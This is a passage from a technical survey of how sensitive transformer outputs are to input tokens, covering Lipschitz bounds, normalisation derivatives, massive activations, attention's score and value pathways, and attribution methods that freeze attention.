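The constant $\sigma$ limits how much the MLP can stretch the difference between two inputs. For a classic MLP, which has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, multiplying the operator norms of the matrices by the steepest slope of the nonlinearity gives a valid $\sigma$, though usually not the smallest. Kim and colleagues note that computing the smallest one exactly is NP-hard even for ordinary feed-forward networks. Llama-style models use a different MLP, SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the input. Its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of $x^2$ does, so it has a finite $\sigma$ only because normalisation keeps its input within a fixed region.

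The formula for a layer also leaves out the value and output matrices of attention. Ding and colleagues absorb the output matrix into $\sigma$ and $\beta_2$. The bound stays valid if $\sigma$ is large enough, but absorbing the matrix hides an effect on the shares. The two matrices scale attention's contribution but not the residual connection's. If together they can stretch a vector by a factor of $w$, attention's term becomes $w\alpha/\beta_1$, and the balance between attention and the residual connection depends on $\beta_1/w$.

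The earlier example with three tokens, two layers and uniform attention shows how much depends on this ratio:

| $\beta_1/w$ | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The attention weights are identical in all three rows, yet the first token's share rises from about a sixth of the last token's share to more than twice it. A wrong value of $\beta_1$ can therefore reverse the ranking of the tokens.

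### The derivative of a normalisation layer

The derivative of a normalisation layer shows what $\beta$ stands in for. RMSNorm, the version without mean subtraction, is

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{|x|^2}{d} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ holds a learned gain for each coordinate, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A change in $x$ alters both the numerator and $r$. The gradient of $r$ is $x/(dr)$, so the quotient rule gives

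$$D\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{1}{r}\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) \left( I - \frac{x x^\top}{d r^2} \right)$$

For LayerNorm, let $\hat{x}$ be $x$ minus the mean of its entries, $s$ the standard deviation (again with $\varepsilon$ under the root) and $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of ones. The derivative is then

$$D\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{1}{s}\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) \left( I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat{x} \hat{x}^\top}{d s^2} \right)$$

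When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the large bracket in each formula is a projection that removes some directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. RMSNorm removes the direction of $x$, since lengthening or shortening $x$ does not change its normalised version. LayerNorm removes the direction of $\hat{x}$ and any change that adds the same number to every coordinate.

With gains of 1, RMSNorm divides $x = (3, 4)$ by its root mean square, 3.54. A small nudge to $x$ along $(3, 4)$ does not change the output, and RMSNorm multiplies a small nudge along $(4, -3)$ by 1/3.54, or 0.28. For $x = (6, 8)$ the output is the same, but the factor is only 0.14, because a nudge of fixed length is a smaller proportion of a longer state. Two tokens whose states differ only in length therefore send identical content through attention, but the sensitivity along that route is inversely proportional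 to the length.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the operator norm of RMSNorm's derivative is at most the largest absolute gain divided by $r$. The natural $\beta$ for a token is therefore $r$ divided by the largest absolute gain, which varies across tokens and layers. It varies between tokens even at the input, where $r$ depends on the token's row in the embedding matrix. A row with a root mean square of 0.02 gives $1/r = 50$, and one with 0.04 gives $1/r = 25$.

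A single $\beta$ for all possible inputs must cover states near zero, where only $\varepsilon$ keeps the derivative finite. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and gains of 1, the largest possible factor is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, about 316. Ding and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant for each normalisation layer over all inputs. Taken literally, this assumption requires that value, and with $\sigma = 1$ and 32 layers, $K_L$ would be about $4 \times 10^{162}$. Using the actual values of $r$ in a given prompt gives a far smaller bound, but it holds only for small changes to that prompt.

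No choice of $\beta$ can represent the projection. This matters less inside a layer, because the residual connection still carries the removed direction forward. The final normalisation has no residual connection around it, so a signal that reaches the last position pointing exactly along $v_n^{(L)}$ has no first-order effect on $y_n$ (again ignoring $\varepsilon$), but it still counts in full towards the bound.

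### Massive activations and the first token

The assumption of one $\beta$ per layer fits trained language models poorly, because a few coordinates of a few token states are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 in each hidden state it shows for LLaMA2-7B. These values are often several orders of magnitude above the median. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they occur in a few fixed coordinates at the starting position or, in some models, at delimiter tokens. They appear after several early layers and shrink near the last layer.

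*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes them mainly to the MLP and reports that they reach hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens.

One such coordinate changes the derivative for all the others. If a state has 4,096 entries of size 1, then $r = 1$. Changing one entry to 1,000 raises $r$ to 15.7, so RMSNorm divides a small change to any of the other 4,095 entries by 15.7.

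The single $\beta_1$ for a layer must be the smallest that occurs, which comes from the ordinary tokens. The bound therefore overstates how strongly attention can pass on a small change in the first token's state, and attention sinks put most of their weight on this token. In the earlier sink example, with three tokens, two layers and constants of 1, the sums over paths are 2.57 for the first token, 0.22 for the second and 1.21 for the third. If the first token's $\beta_1$ is 1,000 in both layers, its sum falls to 0.0018, making it the smallest of the three instead of the largest.

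The sum also depends on when the state becomes massive. If this happens only after the first layer, a signal can leave the first position before the change, so the sum is 0.97 and the token ranks second.

Giving each position its own constant solves the validity problem. The path weight becomes $\alpha_{ji}/\beta_{1,i} + \delta_{ji}$, the MLP factor varies with $j$, and the sum over paths is still an entry in a product of matrices. But the rows of those matrices no longer have a common sum, so the shares are no longer random-walk probabilities and the sum over paths no longer separates into $K_L$ and $A_{ni}$.

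Chen and colleagues measured the effect of RMSNorm directly in language models with 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters. They backpropagated the training loss and compared the size of the gradient on either side of the normalisation. The normalisation shrank the gradient more for tokens with larger states, and most for the first token, which had the largest state.

They also propose a reason for the massive activations. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. In models they trained and in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token's normalised state was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They suggest that a large state offsets this, because the backward pass through RMSNorm divides the gradient by the state's root-mean-square size.

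To test this, they trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model in which they weakened the gradient along the value route but left the forward computation unchanged. The massive activations shrank substantially, but the attention sinks remained. This is good evidence that training pressure produces much of the variation in $\beta$, at least in models of this size.

Another attempt to remove the massive activations failed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 million and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their output. The outlier at the start token reappeared inside that channel. For a standard trained model, measuring $\beta$ at each position is safer than assuming it is uniform.

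### How fast Jacobians grow at initialisation

The normalisation constants also change with depth, which makes the growth of $4^L$ misleading. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) studied an average Jacobian norm in untrained vision transformers, which use image patches as tokens. This norm is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian between two depths, over all pairs of positions, divided by the number of coordinates in the sequence and averaged over random weights.

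In the theory, attention is uniform and runs in both directions. For a long sequence, an attention layer leaves the average roughly unchanged. An MLP layer multiplies it by

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_{21}^2}{2q}$$

where $\sigma_{21}$ describes the scale of the MLP's initial weights and $q$ is the mean squared entry of a token state. The $1/q$ is the square of the normalisation factor $1/r$. Squares add here because random weights send the MLP's contribution in a direction unrelated to the residual connection's, whereas the bound adds the norms as if the two always pointed the same way.

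The states grow as layers add to them, and $q$ rises in proportion to the number of blocks (a block is one attention layer and one MLP). The multiplier at block $b$ is therefore about $1 + \zeta/b$ for some constant $\zeta$, and the product of such multipliers grows like $b^\zeta$, a power of depth instead of an exponential. Alekseev's formula for the exponent is

$$\zeta = \frac{\sigma_{21}^2/2}{\sigma_{21}^2/2 + \sigma_{OV}^2}$$

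where $\sigma_{OV}$ is the corresponding scale for attention's value and output matrices. The standard initialisation of the model in the experiments gives $\zeta = 2/3$. Between block 8 and block 128, the average squared norm should then grow by a factor of about 6.3, and the norm itself by about 2.5. With all constants at 1, the factor in $K_L$ over the same 120 blocks is $4^{120}$, or about $10^{72}$. The two measure different things, a typical nudge to all tokens and the worst nudge to one, but that accounts for very little of a gap this size.

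Alekseev compared the theory's predictions with measurements from a 128-block vision transformer on CIFAR-100 photographs. In the middle and deep blocks, the two typically agreed within a factor of 1.25. The theory was least accurate for the largest attention weights tested.

Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with an S-shaped function such as $\tanh(\alpha h)$, applied to each coordinate $h$. This function responds only to coordinates near zero. As the states spread out, the proportion of such coordinates falls like $1/\sqrt{q}$, which is slower than $1/q$, and the average squared norm grows like $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$ for some constant $\lambda$. In single training runs, models with an S-shaped function failed to converge beyond a certain depth, while those with LayerNorm trained at about the same rate at every depth tested.

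These results are for untrained networks without causal attention, and an average over all positions can't be used to rank the tokens. But they show that the exponential growth of $K_L$ is not a general property of transformers. Much of the growth comes from fixing $\beta$ at 1 while the states grow, and from adding the norms of terms that aren't aligned.

### The Lipschitz constant of attention

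$K_L$ has no constant for changes in the attention weights, because the derivation holds the weights fixed. Letting them vary would require a Lipschitz constant for attention as a whole, which doesn't exist for unbounded inputs. In the one-dimensional example of Kim and colleagues, the output of a token whose state is zero changes with that state at the rate

$$a \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n) + \frac{1}{n}$$

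where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights. Take $a = 1$ and three tokens with states $-s$, 0 and $s$. The middle token's rate is $2s^2/3 + 1/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and about 6,667 for $s = 100$. The output is zero in all three cases, and with fixed weights the rate would always be 1/3.

When the middle state moves off zero, softmax shifts weight from one outer token to the other at a rate proportional to $s$. These tokens are $2s$ apart, so each unit of weight moved shifts the average by $2s$, and the two effects multiply.

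Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores a query against a key by their squared distance instead of their dot product. If the query and key matrices are equal, L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any given sequence length. The language models discussed here use the dot product and depend on normalisation to bound the inputs.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what that buys. If no token state entering causal attention is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

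$$\sqrt{3}\, \|V\| \sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (n+1) + n}$$

$V$ is the value matrix, and $A$ is the scaled product of the key and query matrices, not the matrix of shares. RMSNorm with gains of 1 makes $R = \sqrt{d}$. For $d = 768$, 1,000 tokens and matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 42,000 for a single layer, and it doubles when the prompt is four times as long.

The constant that grows with $\sqrt{n}$ compares the whole output sequence with the whole input sequence, so its growth is not evidence that the last position becomes more sensitive in longer prompts. If every position attends to the same token, a small change to that token moves $n$ outputs by similar amounts, and the combined movement is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as each one. The movement of a single output need not grow. Applying the derivative in Castin and colleagues to one output position gives a limit of $\|V\|(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)$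 at any length. In the same example, this limit is 2,305, compared with 1 when the attention weights are fixed.

Castin and colleagues also give a bound for the whole sequence that doesn't depend on $n$, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|R^2}$, which is about $10^{667}$ here. They constructed inputs for which the constant grows like $\sqrt{n}$ at practical lengths. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, the constant grew more slowly, roughly as $n^{1/4}$, in attention layers of a trained BERT and an untrained GPT-2. In a trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer inputs had larger states after LayerNorm.

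These models are old and small, but the theory has changed little. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) still use both bounds and note that every existing upper bound requires bounded inputs.

### Training transformers with small constants

If ordinary training leads to Lipschitz constants too large to be useful, one can try to enforce small ones. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* for models with up to 145 million parameters. They removed the normalisation layers and divided attention scores by the head dimension instead of its square root. After each training step, they limited the operator norm of every weight matrix, with the norm rescaled for the matrix's dimensions.

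They changed the residual connection as well. As they point out, adding a block's output to its input can double the Lipschitz bound at every layer even if the block does nothing but copy. This is the same doubling that makes $K_L$ equal $4^L$. In a model with $N$ layers, they used the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\, x + \frac{1}{N}\, \mathrm{block}(x)$$

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the block does. With weight norms of at most 1, depth then stops inflating the bound.

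The cost in accuracy was large. The 145-million-parameter models learned to predict the next token of web text, with these results:

| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

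To match the standard model, Newhouse and colleagues had to allow weight norms of up to 16 and train on four times as much text. Once the norms exceed 1, the constants multiply from layer to layer again. On the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with 2 million parameters reached 60 per cent accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its validation loss was lower than a published baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

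A classifier with a smaller guaranteed Lipschitz bound can also be more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers, both plain MLPs with about 45 per cent accuracy. One had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When they altered the images to cause errors, the classifier with the smaller bound kept its accuracy under larger alterations.

The bound is much less informative for the deep language models. From the first row of the table to the third, it rises by a factor of $10^{263}$, while the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens rises elevenfold. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the bound may be loose. This evidence is indirect, because a model with small activations could still respond sharply to a small change in its input.

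## What is lost when attention weights are held fixed?

Changing a token's state changes how well it matches the queries of later positions, and therefore how much those positions attend to it. Holding attention weights fixed leaves this effect out. In many prompts it is the most important effect. For example, a model answering a question about a long document has to find the right sentence before it can copy anything from it.

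### The full derivative of one attention layer

Chowdhury writes out the complete derivative for one attention head with a residual connection, without normalisation or an MLP. Let $i$ be the receiving position and $j$ the sending one, and let $x_j$ be the state at position $j$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a content vector $c_j = W_O W_V x_j$, which combines the value and output matrices. The score is $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head's output is the weighted average $a_i = \sum_{m \le i} \alpha_{im} c_m$. The product rule then gives

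$$\frac{\partial (x_i + a_i)}{\partial x_j} = \delta_{ij} I + \underbrace{\alpha_{ij} W_O W_V}_{\text{value pathway}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m \le i} c_m \left( \frac{\partial \alpha_{im}}{\partial x_j} \right)^{\!\top}}_{\text{score pathway}}$$

The value pathway is the term that frozen attention keeps. The score pathway is the term that it drops.

Take a token $j$ other than $i$. Its state affects only one of the scores at position $i$, namely $s_{ij}$, through its key. If that score rises by a small amount $t$, softmax raises $\alpha_{ij}$ by $\alpha_{ij}(1 - \alpha_{ij})t$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_{im}$ by $\alpha_{im}\alpha_{ij}t$. The head's output therefore moves by $\alpha_{ij}(c_j - a_i)t$. A nudge $e$ to the token's state changes the score by $q_i^\top W_K e / \sqrt{d_k}$, so the whole score pathway for this token is

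$$\alpha_{ij}\,(c_j - a_i)\,\frac{q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Like the value pathway, this term scales with the attention weight, so a token that receives almost no attention has little first-order effect by either route (unless its content or the query is very large). The term also vanishes when one token receives all the attention, because the average $a_i$ then equals that token's content $c_j$, making the difference zero, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is zero for every other token.

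A token's effect on its own position has an extra part, because changing $x_i$ changes the query and hence every score in the row:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m \le i} \alpha_{im}\,(c_m - a_i)\,k_m^\top W_Q$$

This is a covariance between contents and keys, weighted by attention. It does not scale with $\alpha_{ii}$, the token's attention to itself. Suppose a position attends equally to two earlier tokens, with contents 10 and −10 and keys 1 and −1, and not to itself. With $d_k = 1$, its output changes at a rate of 10 per unit change in its query. In this way, the last word of a prompt can determine what a head retrieves even if the head copies nothing from that word.

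### Two tokens with opposite values

The same two contents, 10 and −10, also show how far apart the value and score pathways can be. Let the first token's score exceed the second's by some lead, and consider how the output responds to the first token's score and to its value:

| Score lead | Attention weight | Output | Movement per unit of score | Movement per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
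| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 9.98 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

Suppose attention is split equally between two tokens with values of 10 and −10, and each token's state has two coordinates, one equal to its value and the other to its score. The true Jacobian block for the first token is then $(0.5,\ 5)$, so the output is ten times as sensitive to the token's score as to its value. The block's norm is 5.02, about ten times the frozen-attention bound of 0.5. With values of 1,000 and −1,000, the norm would be about a thousand times the bound. A low frozen-attention bound therefore does not guarantee that a real transformer's sensitivity is low.

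The last row of the table shows a different failure, which affects the exact derivative too. At weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the derivative of the output with respect to the first token's score is only 0.02, because softmax has saturated, as tanh did in the earlier example. Lowering that score by 13.8 puts the second token ahead by 6.9 and moves the output from 9.98 to −9.98. Using the derivative to predict this change gives 0.28 instead of almost 20.

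A head that retrieves reliably works in this saturated region because one key matches its query far better than the others do. Everything the head outputs depends on that match, yet the derivative with respect to the match is close to zero. The derivative with respect to the selected token's content keeps almost its full value, 0.999 here, so a sensitivity measurement on such a head mostly reflects what it copied and hardly reflects how it chose the source.

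The attention weights of real heads can change over much of this range when one word changes. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08, which is equivalent to a drop of 4.3 in the score of "a" relative to the other tokens. For a drop of that size, the slope at 0.87 would have predicted a weight of about 0.38. The head seems to respond to a mismatch between places. Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case, since the median weight for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27.

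### A bound that lets the weights move

Barbero and colleagues give their bound only for frozen attention, but the formulas above give a version without freezing when the states are bounded. States are bounded in a real layer because $x_j$ is the normalised state $\mathrm{norm}_1(v_j)$, whose length cannot exceed some fixed $R$.

Write $V = W_O W_V$ and $B = W_K^\top W_Q / \sqrt{d_k}$. Every content vector has length at most $\|V\|R$, and so does any weighted average of them, which makes $c_j - a_i$ at most $2\|V\|R$ long. The row vector $q_i^\top W_K / \sqrt{d_k}$ is at most $\|B\|R$ long. The part of the score pathway that runs through the key therefore has norm at most $2\alpha_{ij}\|V\|\|B\|R^2$, and the covariance from the query has norm at most $\|V\|\|B\|R^2$. With $z_i$ for the state after attention and the residual connection, as before, the one-layer bound becomes

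$$\left\| \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial v_j} \right\| \le \frac{\kappa\,\alpha_{ij}}{\beta_1} + \left( 1 + \frac{\rho}{\beta_1} \right)\delta_{ij}, \qquad \kappa = \|V\|\,(1 + 2\|B\|R^2), \quad \rho = \|V\|\,\|B\|R^2$$

The MLP factor and the chain rule over layers do not change, so the result is again a sum over paths, or an entry in a product of matrices. Barbero and colleagues are therefore right that the derivation does not need frozen attention. Their two conclusions, that a token's position and its attention weights both matter, also remain valid.

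The constants, however, are much larger. With 768 dimensions, gains of 1, $\beta_1 = 1$ and matrices of norm 1, $R^2$ is 768. The coefficient of $\alpha_{ij}$ rises from 1 to 1,537, and the weight of staying at the same position rises from 1 to 769. Each row sums to 2,306 instead of 2, which multiplies the bound by about $10^{98}$ over 32 layers.

The correction also changes the shares. The frozen bound gave attention and the residual connection equal weight, but attention now has about twice as much. In the example with three tokens, two layers and uniform attention, the shares change from 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 to 0.42, 0.27 and 0.31, so the first token now has a larger share than the last. Both rankings come from worst-case constants, so neither is a measurement. But the frozen bound's ranking can't be defended by arguing that unfreezing attention would only enlarge a factor common to all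 tokens.

Before the work on over-squashing in language models, Fu, Lam and colleagues tried to differentiate through the softmax in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023). They compared decoder-only models with the older encoder-decoder design, in which one network reads the source text and another writes the output while attending to it. They suspected that a decoder-only translator becomes less sensitive to the source sentence as its own output grows longer, because its attention is divided between the two. For one head and one layer, they proved that the norm of the derivative with respect to a source token is at most a constant times that token's attention weight. This matches the corrected bound for a token other than the query, except that their constant contains the norm of the whole matrix of states, which usually grows with the length of the text. The corrected bound uses the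 difference $c_j - a_i$ instead, which avoids that growth.

Fu and colleagues then tried to replace the attention weight with its average. They treated the weight as a random quantity with mean $1/N$ for $N$ available positions and used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a bounded random quantity strays from its mean. The result is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta^2$, the weight is at most

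$$\frac{1}{N} + \sqrt{\ln \frac{1}{\delta}}$$

The square root is about 1.22 at 95 per cent confidence. An attention weight can never exceed 1, so this step does not limit the weight any further, and the theorem does not establish that sensitivity falls as the text gets longer.

Their measurements are better evidence. They added small random perturbations to source vectors at an attention layer and measured how much the output changed, which captures both pathways. The response weakened as the output grew longer in the decoder-only model, but not in the encoder-decoder. They also built a decoder-only model with an additional attention layer that reads only the source. Across 13 translation tasks, this layer raised the average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 30.45 to 31.57. It also increased the parameter count from 29.3 million to 35.6 million, so part of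 the gain may come from size.

### Initialisation and the first hundred steps

Chowdhury's theory of position bias uses only the value pathway, because Chowdhury argues that the score pathway vanishes in an untrained network. When the query and key matrices are random, no token matches another especially well, so the scores are close to zero and attention is close to uniform. Chowdhury adds that every term in the score pathway has an extra factor of order $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the pathway vanishes relative to the value pathway as heads become wider.

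The scaling argument does not work for normalised states. Attention divides scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep their typical size independent of $d_k$, so wider heads don't make attention more uniform. The score pathway does have the extra factor, but it also has the content vector $c_j$ where the value pathway has a matrix, and the vector's entries are about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the matrix's. If the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the prompt is long, the ratio of the two pathways in Frobenius norm is about $d\sigma^2$ for a token other than the query. With Chowdhury's assumed scaling and $d_k = d$, this ratio is 1.

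The theory fits common initialisations better. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and the 896 dimensions of Qwen2-0.5B, the norm of the score pathway is 0.36 times that of the value pathway. Because the two pathways point in unrelated directions, their sum has a Frobenius norm only about 6 per cent larger than that of the value pathway alone. The score pathway also scales with $\alpha_{ij}$, so it barely alters the relative sensitivity of different positions. Chowdhury's simplification is therefore reasonable for describing how sensitivity varies with position in an untrained model, even though the stated reason for it is wrong.

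During training, the query and key matrices adapt to each other, so some pairs of tokens begin to produce large scores and attention moves away from uniform. To track this change, Chowdhury trained a freshly initialised Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps on documents from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. Each step used one window of 2,048 tokens from a pool of 50 documents, for a total of about 205,000 tokens. Before each update, Chowdhury measured the sensitivity to each position on ten held-out sequences, using the gradient of the sum of all the logits as a less compute-intensive substitute for the norm of the full Jacobian block.

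At step 0 the curve was smooth, with high values at both ends of the prompt and a low middle. Within about 50 steps, sharp spikes appeared at particular tokens. The high ends and low middle remained, and the middle fell further relative to the last position.

Chowdhury attributes the spikes to the score pathway "activating". But the measurement covers the whole derivative, and spikes can also arise in the value pathway. When attention concentrates on a token, its $\alpha_{ij}$ increases, and the value pathway's contribution grows in proportion. A second backward pass with the attention weights held constant would separate the two explanations, because any spikes that remained would come from the value pathway. The run does show how early non-uniform sensitivity appears in one model trained on very little text.

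### Freezing attention on purpose

Some researchers who explain individual predictions freeze attention so that the contributions they assign to the input tokens add up to the model's output, a property called conservation. A common starting point is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each entry of a token's state by the corresponding derivative and sums the products.

Gradient × Input satisfies conservation for linear functions, but attention is not linear. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the method breaks conservation in attention. For centred inputs, the discrepancy at each position is twice a covariance between scores and states, multiplied by the gradient of the model's output. The factor of 2 arises because scaling the states scales both the queries and the keys.

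Normalisation causes a worse problem. If a state's variance is 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, Gradient × Input passes only about a hundred-thousandth of the total through LayerNorm. This is because Gradient × Input measures the effect of lengthening a centred state, and the projection described earlier means that lengthening it barely changes its normalised version.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. In code, this takes one "detach" call for each. In the two-token example at 0.999 attention, the first token then receives 9.99 and the second −0.01, which sum to the output, 9.98. They tested explanations on text, images and molecules by adding or removing the inputs ranked most relevant, and the method beat every baseline on most tasks.

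With the attention weights detached, a token that acts only through its query receives no credit, and neither does the query-key match that gave the first token its weight of 0.999. Conservation guarantees only that the credit adds up exactly, so the tokens that decided the outcome may not receive it.

A later method, AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024), also assigns credit to the attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP splits the credit for each product of attention weight and value equally between the two, then passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax with a rule equivalent to Gradient × Input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the remaining step, from the scores to the queries and keys. In Achtibat and colleagues' own evaluation, AttnLRP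 did better than the method of Ali and colleagues.

However, its softmax rule still depends on a local derivative, so it saturates. In the example, the attention weights receive 4.99, half of the output, but the softmax rule passes only 0.07 of that to the scores and loses the rest.

*AtP* (2024) deals with saturation more directly. It improves attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one internal vector with its value on another prompt. Those estimates missed many important components, especially among queries and keys. *AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key and uses the linear approximation only for what comes after. For the reversed scores in the example, this gives the exact change, −19.96, while the plain derivative gives −0.28. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, and it greatly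 reduced the number of missed components.

### Explaining where a head attends

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze attention to trace the computation behind a single output. They replace a model's MLPs with a large set of "features", learned components that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning, and draw a graph of how active features affect one another. With attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier ones. They see this as separating the problem of explaining what the model does given where it attends from the later problem of explaining why it attends there.

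Examples from Ameisen and colleagues show how much an attribution graph can miss when attention weights are held fixed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, followed by a second sentence that broke off after "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model determined that B was right. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

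*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes attention scores in terms of features. Before softmax, a score is the dot product of a query-side vector and a key-side vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and one can list the pairs that contribute most. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads appeared to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

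Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of the relevant heads, leaving the content that those heads copied untouched. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is direct evidence for an effect that a derivative sets to zero when attention weights are held fixed. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suggest that when one head stops attending to the name, a later one compensates. If so, the effect of changing one head's scores can understate how much the model relies on the match.

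The method explains attention scores, but a token's attention weight depends on its score relative to the scores of other tokens. A token can receive a large weight because its own score is high or because the others are low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lowered the other scores. Another obstacle is that the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces a related problem by training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 per cent of the attribution.

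Freezing attention weights is still common. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention probabilities as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

In models with several layers, freezing attention can also hide where a score came from. In the Zambia text, Luger and colleagues asked why the head attended to "a", a word with little meaning of its own. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features into the state at "a". The later head's keys then read those features, so "chikumbuso" helped determine an attention weight between two other positions. The frozen path sum includes the movement of content from "chikumbuso" to "a" and any later copying of that content, but it has no term for the effect on that weight.

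## Does a deep transformer end up depending only on its first token?

In the example with three tokens and uniform attention, the first token's share of the bound rises from 0.32 after two layers to 0.45 after three, 0.90 after ten and 0.998 after 24. This happens because the random walk behind the shares can only stay in place or move back, so it never leaves the first position once it gets there. From every other position it has some chance of moving back at each layer, so with enough layers it almost certainly ends at the first token. The product of the mixing matrices therefore approaches a matrix with ones in the first column and zeros everywhere else.

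A longer prompt delays this only modestly. With 2,048 tokens, uniform attention and constants of 1, the first token has about 80 per cent of the total share after 24 layers and 99 per cent after 40. Each attention step moves the walk to a random position at or before its current one, so it reaches position 1 from position 2,048 in only about nine such steps on average.

Deep models respond to the rest of the prompt as well as its first token, so some assumption in the argument must fail for them. The first token is often the same start marker in every prompt. A 40-layer model that depended on that token alone would then give the same output every time, which would make it almost useless.

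### Proposition B.8

In Proposition B.8 of their 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues express the limit in terms of derivatives. They set $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\sigma$ to 1 and $\beta_3$ to $4^L$, and use the same attention matrix at every layer. They conclude that as $L$ grows, the derivative of $y_n$ with respect to the first token goes to 1, while the derivatives with respect to all other tokens go to 0. They call this a limiting case and add that many mechanisms prevent it in practice.

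The conclusion depends on the value of $\beta_3$, which exactly cancels the growth of the other constants, so $K_L = 1$ and each token's bound equals its share. With $\beta_3 = 1$, the conclusion no longer follows. In the three-token example, the second token's share shrinks like $(3/4)^L$ while $K_L$ grows like $4^L$, so the token's bound grows like $3^L$.

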